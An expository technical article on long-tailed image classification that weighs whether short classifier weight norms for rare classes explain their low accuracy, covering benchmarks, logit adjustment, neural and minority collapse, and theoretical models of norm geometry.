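# Do classifier weight norms explain the accuracy gap between common and rare classes in image recognition?

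## The accuracy gap between common and rare classes, and two accounts of it

Long-tailed recognition is the part of computer vision that deals with classifiers trained on data in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Such data arise naturally. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) released 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, and pointed out that some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others. A network trained on long-tailed data usually does well on the common classes, known as head classes, and much worse on the rare ones, known as tail classes.

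Researchers have offered two explanations for the accuracy gap. The weight-norm account attributes it to the network's last layer, where each class has a vector of weights and the vectors of rare classes are too short. The feature account attributes it to earlier layers, which don't learn features that distinguish images of rare classes well enough. If short vectors were the only cause, rescaling each class's vector would close the gap without new images or further training.

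### How a classifier scores an image

A deep image classifier has two parts. Many layers of computation first turn the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector $x$. A final linear layer, called the classifier from here on, then holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and often a bias term $b_k$ as well. The score of class $k$ is its logit, which Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?*, write out as

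$$z_k = w_k^\top x + b_k = \|w_k\| \, \|x\| \cos\alpha_k + b_k .$$

Here $\|w_k\|$ is the weight norm, the Euclidean length of the weight vector $w_k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the angle between $w_k$ and the features. Dividing $w_k$ by its norm gives the weight direction. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. In joint training, the features and classifier learn together from data in its original class proportions. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

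An image's feature norm $\|x\|$ is the same for every class, so if we ignore bias terms, the ranking of classes depends only on weight norm times cosine. Suppose a head class has a weight norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with some image, while a tail class has a weight norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The image is much closer in direction to the tail class, but the head class ranks higher because its product is larger, 1.0 compared with 0.8.

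### The benchmarks and the gap

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure on uneven data. If 99 of every 100 images show one class, a program that always names that class is right 99 percent of the time and useless for anything else. Researchers therefore use the balanced error, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, define for $L$ classes as the plain average of the per-class error rates:

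$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P(\text{prediction} \neq y \mid \text{true class } y).$$

When a test set has the same number of images in each class, the balanced error equals one minus the overall accuracy. The standard benchmarks all have balanced test sets, no matter how imbalanced their training sets are.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance factor | Test images per class |
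|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 |

The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, made ImageNet-LT and Places-LT by discarding images from two large balanced collections, one of objects and one of scenes, until the class sizes followed a Pareto curve. They report 184,500 training images for Places-LT, but the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), by Zhang, Kang and colleagues, lists 62,500, and the counts per group that other researchers publish add up to 62,500. iNaturalist 2018, a later edition of the species collection, is naturally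 imbalanced. CIFAR-100-LT is a cut-down version of a set of small images, made by the method in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019). Class sizes shrink exponentially from one class to the next, at a rate chosen to give an imbalance factor between 10 and 200. The table shows the common choice of 100, for which *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports 10,847 images.

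Liu and colleagues also introduced the three groups that researchers use to report results: Many, for classes with more than 100 training images; Medium, for those with 20 to 100; and Few, for those with fewer than 20. In *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020) counted 391 Many, 473 Medium and 136 Few classes in ImageNet-LT. The Few group contains almost 14 percent of the classes but only 1,643 images, which is about 1.4 percent of the total and an average of about twelve per class.

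Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) published the most cited measurement of the gap in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network of moderate size, on ImageNet-LT for 90 passes through the data, training its representation and classifier together. It reached 65.9 percent accuracy on Many classes, 37.5 percent on Medium classes, 7.7 percent on Few classes and 44.4 percent overall. The accuracy gap, Many minus Few, is 58.2 points. In a typical Few class, the network recognised about four of the 50 test images. Zhang, Li and Zhu still used these figures as their baseline in 2026.

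With a larger network, ResNeXt-152, Kang and colleagues got 69.1 percent on Many and 10.4 percent on Few, so the gap was, if anything, slightly wider. The gap also varies a good deal between datasets. Their baseline gap was 37.5 points on Places-LT and 15.0 on iNaturalist 2018 (72.2 against 57.2 percent, with a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs), even though iNaturalist has nearly twice the imbalance factor of ImageNet-LT. The networks and the total amounts of data differ as well, so these three results can't establish a general rule, but the ratio between the largest and smallest class clearly does not determine the gap by itself. The group averages also do not describe every class. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which some tail classes scored higher than some head classes.

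### Where the fault might lie

The weight-norm account goes back to an observation by Kang and colleagues that, after joint training, the norm of a class's weight vector correlates with the number of training images in the class. A longer vector gives the class a larger region of feature space. If two classes have weight vectors at right angles and with equal norms, the boundary between them lies 45 degrees from each vector. Doubling the length of the common class's vector moves the boundary to about 63 degrees from it, so the common class covers more than two thirds of the angle between the vectors. Rare-class images whose features lie between 45 and 63 degrees from the common class's vector are then misclassified, although their features point closer to the rare class's vector.

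Training might produce such lengths, according to Zhang, Li and Zhu, because the total update to a class's weights is roughly proportional to how often the class appears. Frequent classes therefore end up with larger norms and larger bias terms. This explanation is common and often stated strongly. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025), for example, states without qualification that the classifier's bias towards head classes arises from imbalanced weight norms.

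The feature account holds that the network learns worse features for rare classes. One proposed reason is scarcity. Twelve photographs of a bird will not show it in every pose, season and light, so a network trained on only those twelve may represent a thirteenth very differently. Sharma and colleagues say the learned representations leave out variation that is missing from the training set. Another proposed reason is that head images dominate training, so the network develops features that suit head classes. *Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2025) takes this view and reports that feature strength is strongly biased towards frequent classes. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024), by Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, also places the bias in the feature extraction step. Pretraining on far larger collections does not obviously remove the problem. *LIFT+*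 (2025) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, raised accuracy on head classes but lowered it on tail classes, even under a balanced loss. It suggests that fine-tuning may distort the representation of the tail. If the features of a rare class overlap with those of its neighbours, changing the weight norms cannot separate them.

Few researchers accept only one of the two accounts. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025), for instance, lists poor feature spaces and biased decision boundaries as the two primary causes. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not harm the features much, and Sharma and colleagues also judged the biased boundaries to be the bigger problem. Sharma's group trained a separate network for each of the three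 groups of classes and assumed an oracle that sends every test image to the right network. Few accuracy then matched Many accuracy. However, this setup makes rare classes easier to classify, because the Few network on ImageNet-LT chooses among only 136 classes, which include none of the head classes that a rare image might resemble.

Short weight vectors could also be a symptom of poor learning rather than a cause of the accuracy gap. Zhang, Li and Zhu argue that the small norms of rare classes reflect underfitted features, meaning that the network has learned too little about them, though they note that other researchers interpret the same poor results as overfitting. If the underfitting account is right, norms and accuracy would fall together as classes get rarer, even if small norms caused little of the gap.

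### What "the classifier is biased" can mean

Much of the literature describes the classifier as biased towards common classes without specifying how. The description covers at least three different faults, which need different fixes.

Wrong norms are the fault just described. The cure is to multiply each weight vector by a suitable factor and leave its direction alone.

With only a dozen examples, training may point a tail class's weight vector in the wrong direction, which rescaling cannot fix. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) criticises norm correction for this reason, arguing that the normalised weights are often far from the best ones for the features the network has learned. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* that directions can be at fault independently of norms.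 Their classifier scores classes by cosine alone, so the norms are equal by design, yet retraining it on frozen features still raised Few accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 6.92 points. However, their starting model had already been trained with a loss that compensates for class frequency, so the gain is weak evidence of how much misdirection plain joint training causes.

The remaining possibility is a wrong overall offset, which can occur even if the classifier has learned correctly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, where $P(x \mid y)$ measures how well the image fits the class and $P(y)$ is how common the class is. A network trained on long-tailed data learns to include $P(y)$, which is correct for data with the same class frequencies. On a balanced test set every class is equally common, so the best answer is the class with the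 highest $P(x \mid y)$. Menon and colleagues show that subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit removes the effect of $P(y)$. This method, called logit adjustment, usually includes a tunable multiplier on the logarithm. The correction can be large. In ImageNet-LT the most common class is 256 times as frequent as the rarest, so a network with perfect probability estimates would score the rarest class above the most common one only for an image that fits it more than 256 times as well.

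Changing the norm of a class's weight vector multiplies its logit by a positive factor, whereas logit adjustment adds an offset, so the two methods can rank classes differently. Suppose that, for some image, the rarest class in ImageNet-LT has a logit of −1 and the most common class has a logit of 3. Rescaling the weight vectors cannot change the sign of either logit, so the common class's logit stays higher. Logit adjustment raises the rare class's logit to about 9.1 and the common class's to about 7.5, so the rare class ranks higher.

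The three faults are hard to tell apart by inspecting a trained network. Kang and colleagues dropped the bias terms from their rescaled classifier because they had a negligible effect. Any preference for frequent classes in their networks must therefore be mostly in the weight vectors, as extra length, a tilt towards the features that all images share, or both. Longer vectors for common classes might therefore reflect an offset. Methods that rebalance the whole network during training make the faults even harder to separate because, as Terven and colleagues point out, a gain in accuracy on rare classes could come from better features, a better boundary or a changed prior.

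### Four tests for the weight-norm account

If tail classes score lower mainly because their weight vectors are shorter, four things ought to be true.

1. Weight norms rise with class frequency in networks trained on long-tailed data.
2. They do so in every training setup that produces the gap, whatever the optimiser, loss or network.
3. Equalising the norms, with the features, weight directions and bias terms held fixed, removes the gap.
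4. Classes with equal weight norms have similar accuracy.

A correlation between norms and frequency is the easiest of these to find and the least informative. Class frequency affects nearly everything a network learns about a class, including its features, so norms could follow frequency without causing the accuracy gap. Varying the setup is a stricter test, because if the usual norm pattern causes the gap, it has to be present wherever the gap is. Two results already give reason for doubt. Menon and colleagues found that the pattern disappears under Adam, a popular optimiser, and *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports models in which the weight vectors of rare classes lie further from the average vector than those of common classes.

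Equalising the norms is the only direct intervention of the four, and everything else must stay fixed for it to work as a test. Retraining the classifier on balanced data also tends to even out the norms, but it changes the directions too, so an improvement could come from either change. Classes with equal norms may still differ somewhat in accuracy, because some things are harder to recognise than others however many pictures one has. These differences count against the norm account only if they are large compared with the gap it is meant to explain.

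The accuracy gap can shrink because accuracy on common classes falls, so closing it by evening out the weight norms is not decisive evidence that the norms caused it. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a gap of zero and an accuracy of 0.1 percent. When Kang and colleagues partly evened out the weight norms of their iNaturalist network, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 65.9 percent on rare classes (Few) and fell from 72.2 to 65.6 percent on common classes (Many). The gap went from 15.0 points to slightly below zero, and the drop on common classes accounted for over two fifths of that change. Overall accuracy improved from 61.7 to 65.6 percent, so the correction was worth making. But they had chosen its strength by tuning, and any adjustment that gradually shifts predictions from common to rare classes is likely to pass through a point where the two groups score alike, whatever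 caused the gap.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", the tendency of methods that enforce equality between groups to do so partly by making the better-off group worse off. Some loss of accuracy on head classes is legitimate, though. When images could plausibly belong to either a common or a rare class, removing the common class's unearned advantage will cause some of its images to be classified as the rare one, even by an ideal classifier. A fall in Many accuracy therefore does not refute the weight-norm account, and closing the gap is not enough to prove it. For the account to hold on ImageNet-LT, Few accuracy must rise from 7.7 percent to near the 65.9 percent that Many classes started with, with only a modest loss of accuracy on head classes.

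## What theory says about weight norms under class imbalance

### The boundary between a head class and a tail class

A longer weight vector helps a class only when it changes which logit is highest. To find where that happens, Zhang, Li and Zhu set the logits of a head class $h$ and a tail class $t$ equal:

$$\big(\|w_h\|\cos\alpha_h - \|w_t\|\cos\alpha_t\big)\,\|x\| + (b_h - b_t) = 0 .$$

Points that satisfy this equation lie on the boundary between the two classes. Without bias terms the feature norm drops out. An image whose features lie within 90 degrees of the head class's weight vector then goes to the tail class only if

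$$\frac{\cos\alpha_t}{\cos\alpha_h} > \frac{\|w_h\|}{\|w_t\|} .$$

Take an image with a feature norm of 10. The head class has a weight norm of 1.5 and its weight vector is 50 degrees from the features. The tail class has a weight norm of 1.0 and its weight vector is 40 degrees away. The logits are

$$z_h = 10 \times 1.5 \times \cos 50^\circ = 9.64, \qquad z_t = 10 \times 1.0 \times \cos 40^\circ = 7.66 .$$

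The head class wins, although the features point ten degrees closer to the tail class. With only these two classes, softmax gives the head class a probability of 88 percent. If we shorten the head vector to 1.0, its logit falls to 6.43 and the tail class wins with a probability of 77 percent. If we don't shorten it, the tail class wins only when the features lie within about 15 degrees of the tail vector.

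If the angles are swapped, so that the features lie 40 degrees from the head vector and 50 degrees from the tail vector, equal norms give the head class 7.66 and the tail class 6.43, and a tail image stays misclassified. Equalising the norms can therefore correct only those tail images whose features already point closer to the tail vector than to the head vector. The number of such images can't be determined from the formula.

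If the classifier has bias terms, the feature norm can affect which class it predicts. In the example with equal norms, the tail class scores 1.23 higher than the head class, so a head-class bias 1.3 larger than the tail-class bias would change the prediction to the head class. If the feature norm were 20, the tail class would lead by 2.46, and the same bias difference would not change the prediction.

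### Why frequent classes tend to get longer weight vectors

The usual explanation starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. As *MARGIN* (2026) sets out, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ if the image belongs to class $j$ and $p_j$ if it does not, where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives the class. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the weight vector by

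$$\Delta w_j = \begin{cases} +\eta\,(1-p_j)\,x & \text{if the image belongs to class } j,\\ -\eta\,p_j\,x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each image pulls the vector of its own class towards its features and pushes all the other vectors away from them.

At the start of training on ImageNet-LT, each of the 1,000 classes has a probability of about 0.001. If the probabilities stayed there for one pass through the data, the largest class, with 1,280 images, would receive pulls totaling about 1,279 and pushes totaling about 115, for a net effect of +1,164. The smallest class, with five images, would receive pulls totaling about 5 and pushes totaling about 116, for a net effect of −111. The resulting weight norms also depend on how similar the features of different images are.

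This early phase fits the rule of thumb that Zhang, Li and Zhu use, in which the total update to a class grows in proportion to its frequency. The rule can't hold for the whole of training, because the pull has strength $1-p_j$ and so fades as the network becomes confident about a class. If norms were proportional to frequency, the longest vector in an ImageNet-LT classifier would be 256 times as long as the shortest. One of the models described below gives a ratio of about 4 for the same imbalance.

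A deeper problem with reading much into norms is that the cross-entropy loss alone does not determine them. They also depend on weight decay, the starting point and the optimiser. If we add the same vector to the weight vector of every class, all the logits of an image change by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities even though the norms change. Suppose a head class has the weight vector (2, 0) and a tail class has (0, 1), with norms of 2 and 1. Adding (−1, 1) to both gives (1, 1) and (−1, 2), with norms of 1.41 and 2.24. The tail class now has the longer vector, but the classifier makes the same predictions.

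In plain gradient descent, the updates from any one image add up to zero across the classes, so the sum of all the weight vectors stays where it started, apart from the shrinkage due to weight decay. Adam divides the step for each individual weight by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that receives small gradients can move about as far as one that receives large ones. The steps then no longer cancel across classes, and a frequent class need not end up with a longer vector than a rare one.

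Menon and colleagues found opposite norm patterns under Adam and under gradient descent with momentum. They attribute the difference to implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to settle on one particular solution among the many that fit the training data equally well. They cite earlier work on the implicit bias of gradient descent but do not derive the norms that Adam should produce, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

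In an appendix, Menon and colleagues address a related argument for equalising norms, that it should widen the margins of tail classes. With two classes whose weight vectors are exact opposites, the distance from an image to the boundary is its score divided by the weight norm, so a shorter vector with the same score means a larger distance. With more classes, the distance depends on the length of the difference between two weight vectors. Two vectors of length 1 differ by a vector of length 1.41 when they are at right angles, and by one of length 0.35 when they are 20 degrees apart. For the same gap between logits, an image is therefore about four times as far from the boundary in the second case, although the norms are the same. Menon and colleagues conclude that controlling each norm does not necessarily control the margin.

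### Logit adjustment, and why rescaling is not equivalent

Bayes' rule gives a correction that does not refer to norms at all. The best choice for the balanced error is, as before, the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, which is also the class with the highest $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$. Suppose that the logits $s_y(x)$ give the right probabilities for the long-tailed data, so that $P(y \mid x) \propto e^{s_y(x)}$. Then

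$$\arg\max_y P(x \mid y) = \arg\max_y \frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{P(y)} = \arg\max_y \big[\, s_y(x) - \ln P(y) \,\big].$$

Menon and colleagues apply this to a trained network by predicting the class with the highest $f_y(x) - \tau \ln \pi_y$, where $f_y$ is the network's logit and $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. The derivation gives $\tau = 1$, but other values are useful because neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, and changing $\tau$ partly corrects for this.

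They also build the offset into the training loss:

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = \ln\Big[1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \Big(\frac{\pi_{y'}}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{f_{y'}(x) - f_y(x)}\Big].$$

When $\tau = 1$ and the rival class is 100 times as frequent as the correct one, the loss multiplies the rival's term by 100. To lower the loss, the network has to raise the tail class's score further above the rival's.

Logit adjustment is Fisher consistent for the balanced error, meaning that any classifier minimising its expected loss also minimises the balanced error. Rescaling the weights is not Fisher consistent, because it divides the logit $f_y$, whereas Bayes' rule requires dividing $e^{f_y}$ by the class frequency.

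As the earlier example with logits of −1 and 3 showed, rescaling cannot lift a negative logit above a positive one. Suppose a tail class has a logit of −0.5 and a head class, 100 times as frequent, has a logit of 2.0. Making the tail vector four times as long lowers its logit to −2.0. Logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$ raises the tail logit by $\ln 100 = 4.61$ relative to the head logit. With the head logit held at 2.0, the tail logit becomes 4.11, so the tail class ranks higher.

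Rescaling can reverse the ranking when both logits are positive, but the result then depends on an arbitrary constant, since adding the same number to both logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding 3 to both logits in the example gives 2.5 and 5.0. Multiplying the tail logit by 2.5 then raises it to 6.25, and the tail class wins, whereas the same factor applied to the original pair leaves the tail class behind, at −1.25 against 2.0. Logit adjustment puts the tail class ahead by 2.11 in both cases.

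Menon and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial problem with two overlapping round clouds of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with only 5 percent of the points in the first cloud. The best boundary for the balanced error is a straight line through the origin. The boundary given by the true probabilities for the imbalanced data is parallel to that line, displaced by an offset of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Over 100 trials with 10,000 training points each, logit adjustment came close to the best possible balanced error, while weight normalisation made the error worse at every strength they tried. The offset is the only fault in this problem, so the test shows that rescaling cannot repair an offset. It does not show how much of a real network's accuracy gap is due to an offset.

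Consistency also describes only what happens with unlimited data. A network that has seen twelve photographs of a bird may estimate $P(y \mid x)$ badly, and subtracting the correct logarithm from that estimate may not give a good prediction. In practice, an inconsistent method can do as well or better.

### Neural collapse on balanced data

Predicting the norms themselves requires a model of how weights and features develop together. The full problem is too complicated to solve, so theorists simplify it. In the layer-peeled model, which Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, introduced, everything below the last layer disappears. The optimiser may place the features $h_{k,i}$ of each training image wherever it likes, subject to limits on the average squared norms:

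$$\text{minimise}\ \operatorname{mean}_{\text{images}}\, \ell(W h_{k,i},\, k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{mean}_{k}\, \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W, \quad \operatorname{mean}_{k}\, \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, \|h_{k,i}\|^2 \le E_H .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on image $i$ of class $k$. The second limit averages the features within each class and then across classes, so every class counts equally. The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ stand in for weight decay. The rationale for the model is that a large network can arrange the features of its training images in almost any way, so the features it learns should be close to the ones that minimise the loss.

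The model's first task was to explain neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020. They had trained networks on balanced data long after the networks classified every training image correctly. Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, summarise the pattern as four properties:

- The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and spread out to form a simplex equiangular tight frame.
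- Each weight vector lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

A simplex equiangular tight frame is a set of $K$ vectors of equal length in which every pair forms the same angle, and that angle is as wide as possible. Up to rotation, the vectors are the columns of

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\,\Big(I_K - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

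where $I_K$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The cosine between any two of them is $-1/(K-1)$. Three vectors lie 120 degrees apart, four point to the corners of a tetrahedron at about 109.5 degrees, and 1,000 are almost at right angles. Fang and colleagues prove that, with balanced classes and cross-entropy loss, every optimal solution of the layer-peeled model has this form. The weight norms are then all equal, and so are the feature norms.

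### Minority collapse

Class imbalance breaks this symmetry. Fang and colleagues studied data with two class sizes, in which each head class has $R$ times as many images as each tail class. As $R$ grows, the angles between the tail classes' weight vectors shrink. In their numerical solutions, the angles reach zero at a finite value of $R$ and the tail vectors have about the same length, so all the tail classes effectively share a single weight vector, which they call minority collapse. They prove only the slightly weaker result that the differences between tail vectors vanish as $R$ tends to infinity.

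The collapse occurs because the total size of the weights and features is limited. Head images account for nearly all of the loss, so separating head classes reduces it more than separating tail classes does. The threshold for collapse is lower when the limits are tighter or there are fewer tail classes. In real networks, stronger weight decay also made the collapse happen earlier.

Fang and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG and ResNet networks trained for 350 epochs on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, two ten-class collections of small images. The tail vectors became parallel once the imbalance was large enough. With seven head classes, this happened in a ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST. When they set the ratio to infinity, the standard deviation of the tail norms was at most about 0.014 percent of their average.

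Changing the lengths of the weight vectors cannot fix complete minority collapse, because the tail classes' vectors all point in the same direction. Lengthening them equally may move images from head classes to the tail as a whole, but the network still cannot tell one tail class from another. If their lengths differ, the longest vector gives the highest logit among the tail classes whenever their logits are positive, whatever the image shows. However, complete collapse required far more imbalance than the factor of 256 in ImageNet-LT, and the threshold, which was found with ten classes, may be quite different for 1,000.

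In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues separated the effect of head images from the effect of scarcity by keeping five or six training images in each tail class and changing only the size of the head classes. Accuracy on the tail classes was worse when the head classes were 1,000 times the size of the tail classes than when all classes were equally small. The tail classes had lost no images, so the extra head images must have caused the drop. Repeating the tail images during training recovered part of the lost accuracy. For a VGG-11 on FashionMNIST with three head classes, it raised tail accuracy from 15.3 to 41.1 percent. But repetition changes both the features and the classifier, so the improvement doesn't show which was at fault. The best result never came from repeating each tail image 1,000 times, which would have balanced the classes exactly.

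### How norms and angles change with imbalance

Minority collapse makes some training errors unavoidable, because the network cannot separate the tail classes even on the training set. Large networks usually do fit their training data, and Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out what happens in that case. They too treat the features as free variables, but look for the smallest weights and features that classify every training image with a fixed margin:

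$$\min_{W,H}\ \tfrac12\|W\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\|H\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_{y_i} - w_c)^\top h_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and every } c \ne y_i .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The problem describes the limit as weight decay approaches zero.

For $k$ classes, the solution gives every training image a logit of $1 - 1/k$ for the correct class and $-1/k$ for each of the others, whatever the imbalance. The norms and angles adjust to produce these logits with the smallest total penalty. Lengthening a head weight vector by a given factor adds the same penalty as lengthening a tail vector of the same length, but it allows many more images to have shorter features. The solution therefore has long weight vectors and short features for head classes.

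When half the classes have $R$ times as many images as the other half, Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that

$$\frac{\|w_{\text{head}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{tail}}\|^2} = \frac{(1-2/k)\sqrt{R} + \tfrac{1}{k}\sqrt{(R+1)/2}}{(1-2/k) + \tfrac{1}{k}\sqrt{(R+1)/2}} .$$

With many classes, the right-hand side is close to $\sqrt{R}$, so the ratio of the norms is close to the fourth root of $R$. For 1,000 classes and an imbalance of 256, the head vectors are about 4 times as long as the tail vectors. The table gives the model's predictions for ten classes, five common and five rare.

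| Prediction for ten classes | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head weight norm divided by tail weight norm | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.40 | 3.01 |
| Head feature norm divided by tail feature norm | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Angle between two head weight vectors | 96° | 98° | 99° | 99° |
| Angle between two tail weight vectors | 96° | 88° | 70° | 48° |
| Angle between a head weight vector and its class mean | 0° | 5° | 6° | 6° |
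| Angle between a tail weight vector and its class mean | 0° | 15° | 36° | 55° |

The tail vectors move closer together as $R$ grows, but slowly. They would still be almost 10 degrees apart at an imbalance of a million to one, so this model reaches minority collapse only in the limit. The difference from the layer-peeled model comes from regularisation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that weight decay affects only the overall scale of the solution on balanced data, but changes its shape on imbalanced data with more than two classes. No fixed amount of weight decay produces exactly the geometry in the table. A measured norm ratio therefore depends on the training settings as well as the class sizes.

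The model's most important prediction for the weight-norm account is that the network classifies head and tail training images with equal logit margins, even though head classes have longer weight vectors, as the account requires. The difference between the head logit and the tail logit is +1 at the head class's mean and −1 at the tail class's mean, so the boundary is equally far from both. The shorter head features cancel the advantage of the longer head weights. Equalising the norms wouldn't change the prediction for any training image, because only the correct class has a positive logit, but it would move the boundary closer to the head class's mean.

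Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared the predictions with ResNet-18 networks trained far past zero training error on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks came much closer to the predicted geometry than to the symmetric frame. Agreement was better for the weights than for the features, and it got worse at higher imbalance, where the theory matters most for long-tailed recognition.

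Other work leaves open how steeply norms should rise with class frequency. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) studies images that can carry several labels, where only the single-label images are imbalanced. Dividing each weight vector by the square root of its class count brought the weights closest to the symmetric pattern. At an imbalance of 256, norms that follow the square root would differ by a factor of 16, compared with 4 under the fourth-root rule. Both rules could be right because the settings differ, but the fourth-root rule does not hold in every setting.

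Studies disagree more about the direction of the weight vectors. In the table, tail weight vectors point further away from their class means than head vectors do. *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026) argues that head vectors point further away, because head classes have more varied images and need wider margins, while tail vectors stay close to their class means. Wang and colleagues found that the angle between weight vectors and class means was about the same for head, medium and tail classes in networks trained with imbalance factors of 100 and 200.

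Misalignment does harm even when all norms are equal, whichever classes it affects most. Wang and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which the class means and the weight vectors each form a perfectly symmetric frame, with all norms equal, but one frame is rotated by an angle $\alpha$ from the other. When small random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs the features, the error probability behaves like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. The rotation reduces the best achievable $\beta$ to at most $\cos^2\alpha$ times its original value. A rotation of 36 degrees would cut it by about a third.

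### From training points to test images

The models with free features contain no images, so they describe where the features of training images end up but cannot predict where a network will put the features of a new image. In the ideal solution, the features of every training image equal the mean for its class. The features of test images differ from that mean, and the feature account is a claim about how much they differ. The models can therefore explain why norms differ between classes, but they cannot show whether the difference causes errors on test images. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) calls a direct link between neural collapse and generalisation an open problem.

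The models' assumptions also fit some benchmarks better than others. The main results for imbalanced data assume two class sizes, while long-tailed data have many. The analysis by Thrampoulidis and colleagues requires at least $k-1$ feature dimensions for $k$ classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-LT but far too few for the 8,142 of iNaturalist 2018. The theory also describes networks after very long training, whereas the usual baseline on ImageNet-LT stops after 90 epochs.

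Mor and Carmon take the opposite approach. They hold the features fixed, train only a linear classifier and calculate its error on new examples. The features of class $y$ are random points scattered evenly around a mean $\mu_y$, in a space with so many dimensions that the classifier can fit every training example. Under these conditions, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to the classifier with the largest margin. Without bias terms, and as the number of dimensions grows, the weight vector of class $y$ approaches

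$$w_y = \bar{x}_y - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c} \bar{x}_k ,$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the sum of the training features in class $k$ and $c$ is the number of classes.

If five head classes have 500 training examples each and five tail classes have 5 each, the formula gives head weight vectors about 3.8 times as long as tail vectors. But examples from other classes supply 86 percent of a tail vector's squared length. Mor and Carmon attribute poor accuracy on rare classes to this effect, in which noise from head examples dominates the tail vector.

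The probability that a test example of class $y$ scores higher for class $k$ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s_y\sqrt{N_y}}{\sqrt{1 + N_k/N_y}}\right),$$

where $N_y$ is the number of training examples in class $y$, $s_y$ measures how strongly its features stand out from the noise, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With a signal strength of 1, a tail class with 5 examples loses to a head class with 500 in 41 percent of cases. If the head class also had only 5 examples, the figure would be 5.7 percent. As in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, adding head examples harms the tail class even though it keeps all of its own.

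In this model, rescaling the ten weight vectors to equal length reduces the tail class's error against a head class from 41 to about 29 percent. The gain is small because the rescaling also magnifies the sum $\frac{1}{c}\sum_k \bar{x}_k$, which every weight vector contains. Before rescaling, this shared part cancels in every comparison between classes, so removing it doesn't change the predictions. If we remove it first and then equalise the lengths, the error falls to 5.7 percent. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore respond very differently to the same norm correction.

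Even then, longer vectors for tail classes give a lower error than equal lengths do. Mor and Carmon analyse margin adjustment, which trains the classifier to give each class its own margin. With equal signal strengths and no bias terms, the best margins are inversely proportional to class size. The tail vectors are then ten times as long as the head vectors, not counting the shared part, and the error falls to 1.3 percent.

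The model assumes that the features are fixed and equally good for every class, so these numbers are a best case for correcting the classifier. If we halve the signal strength of the tail class, the error under the best margins rises tenfold, to about 13 percent.
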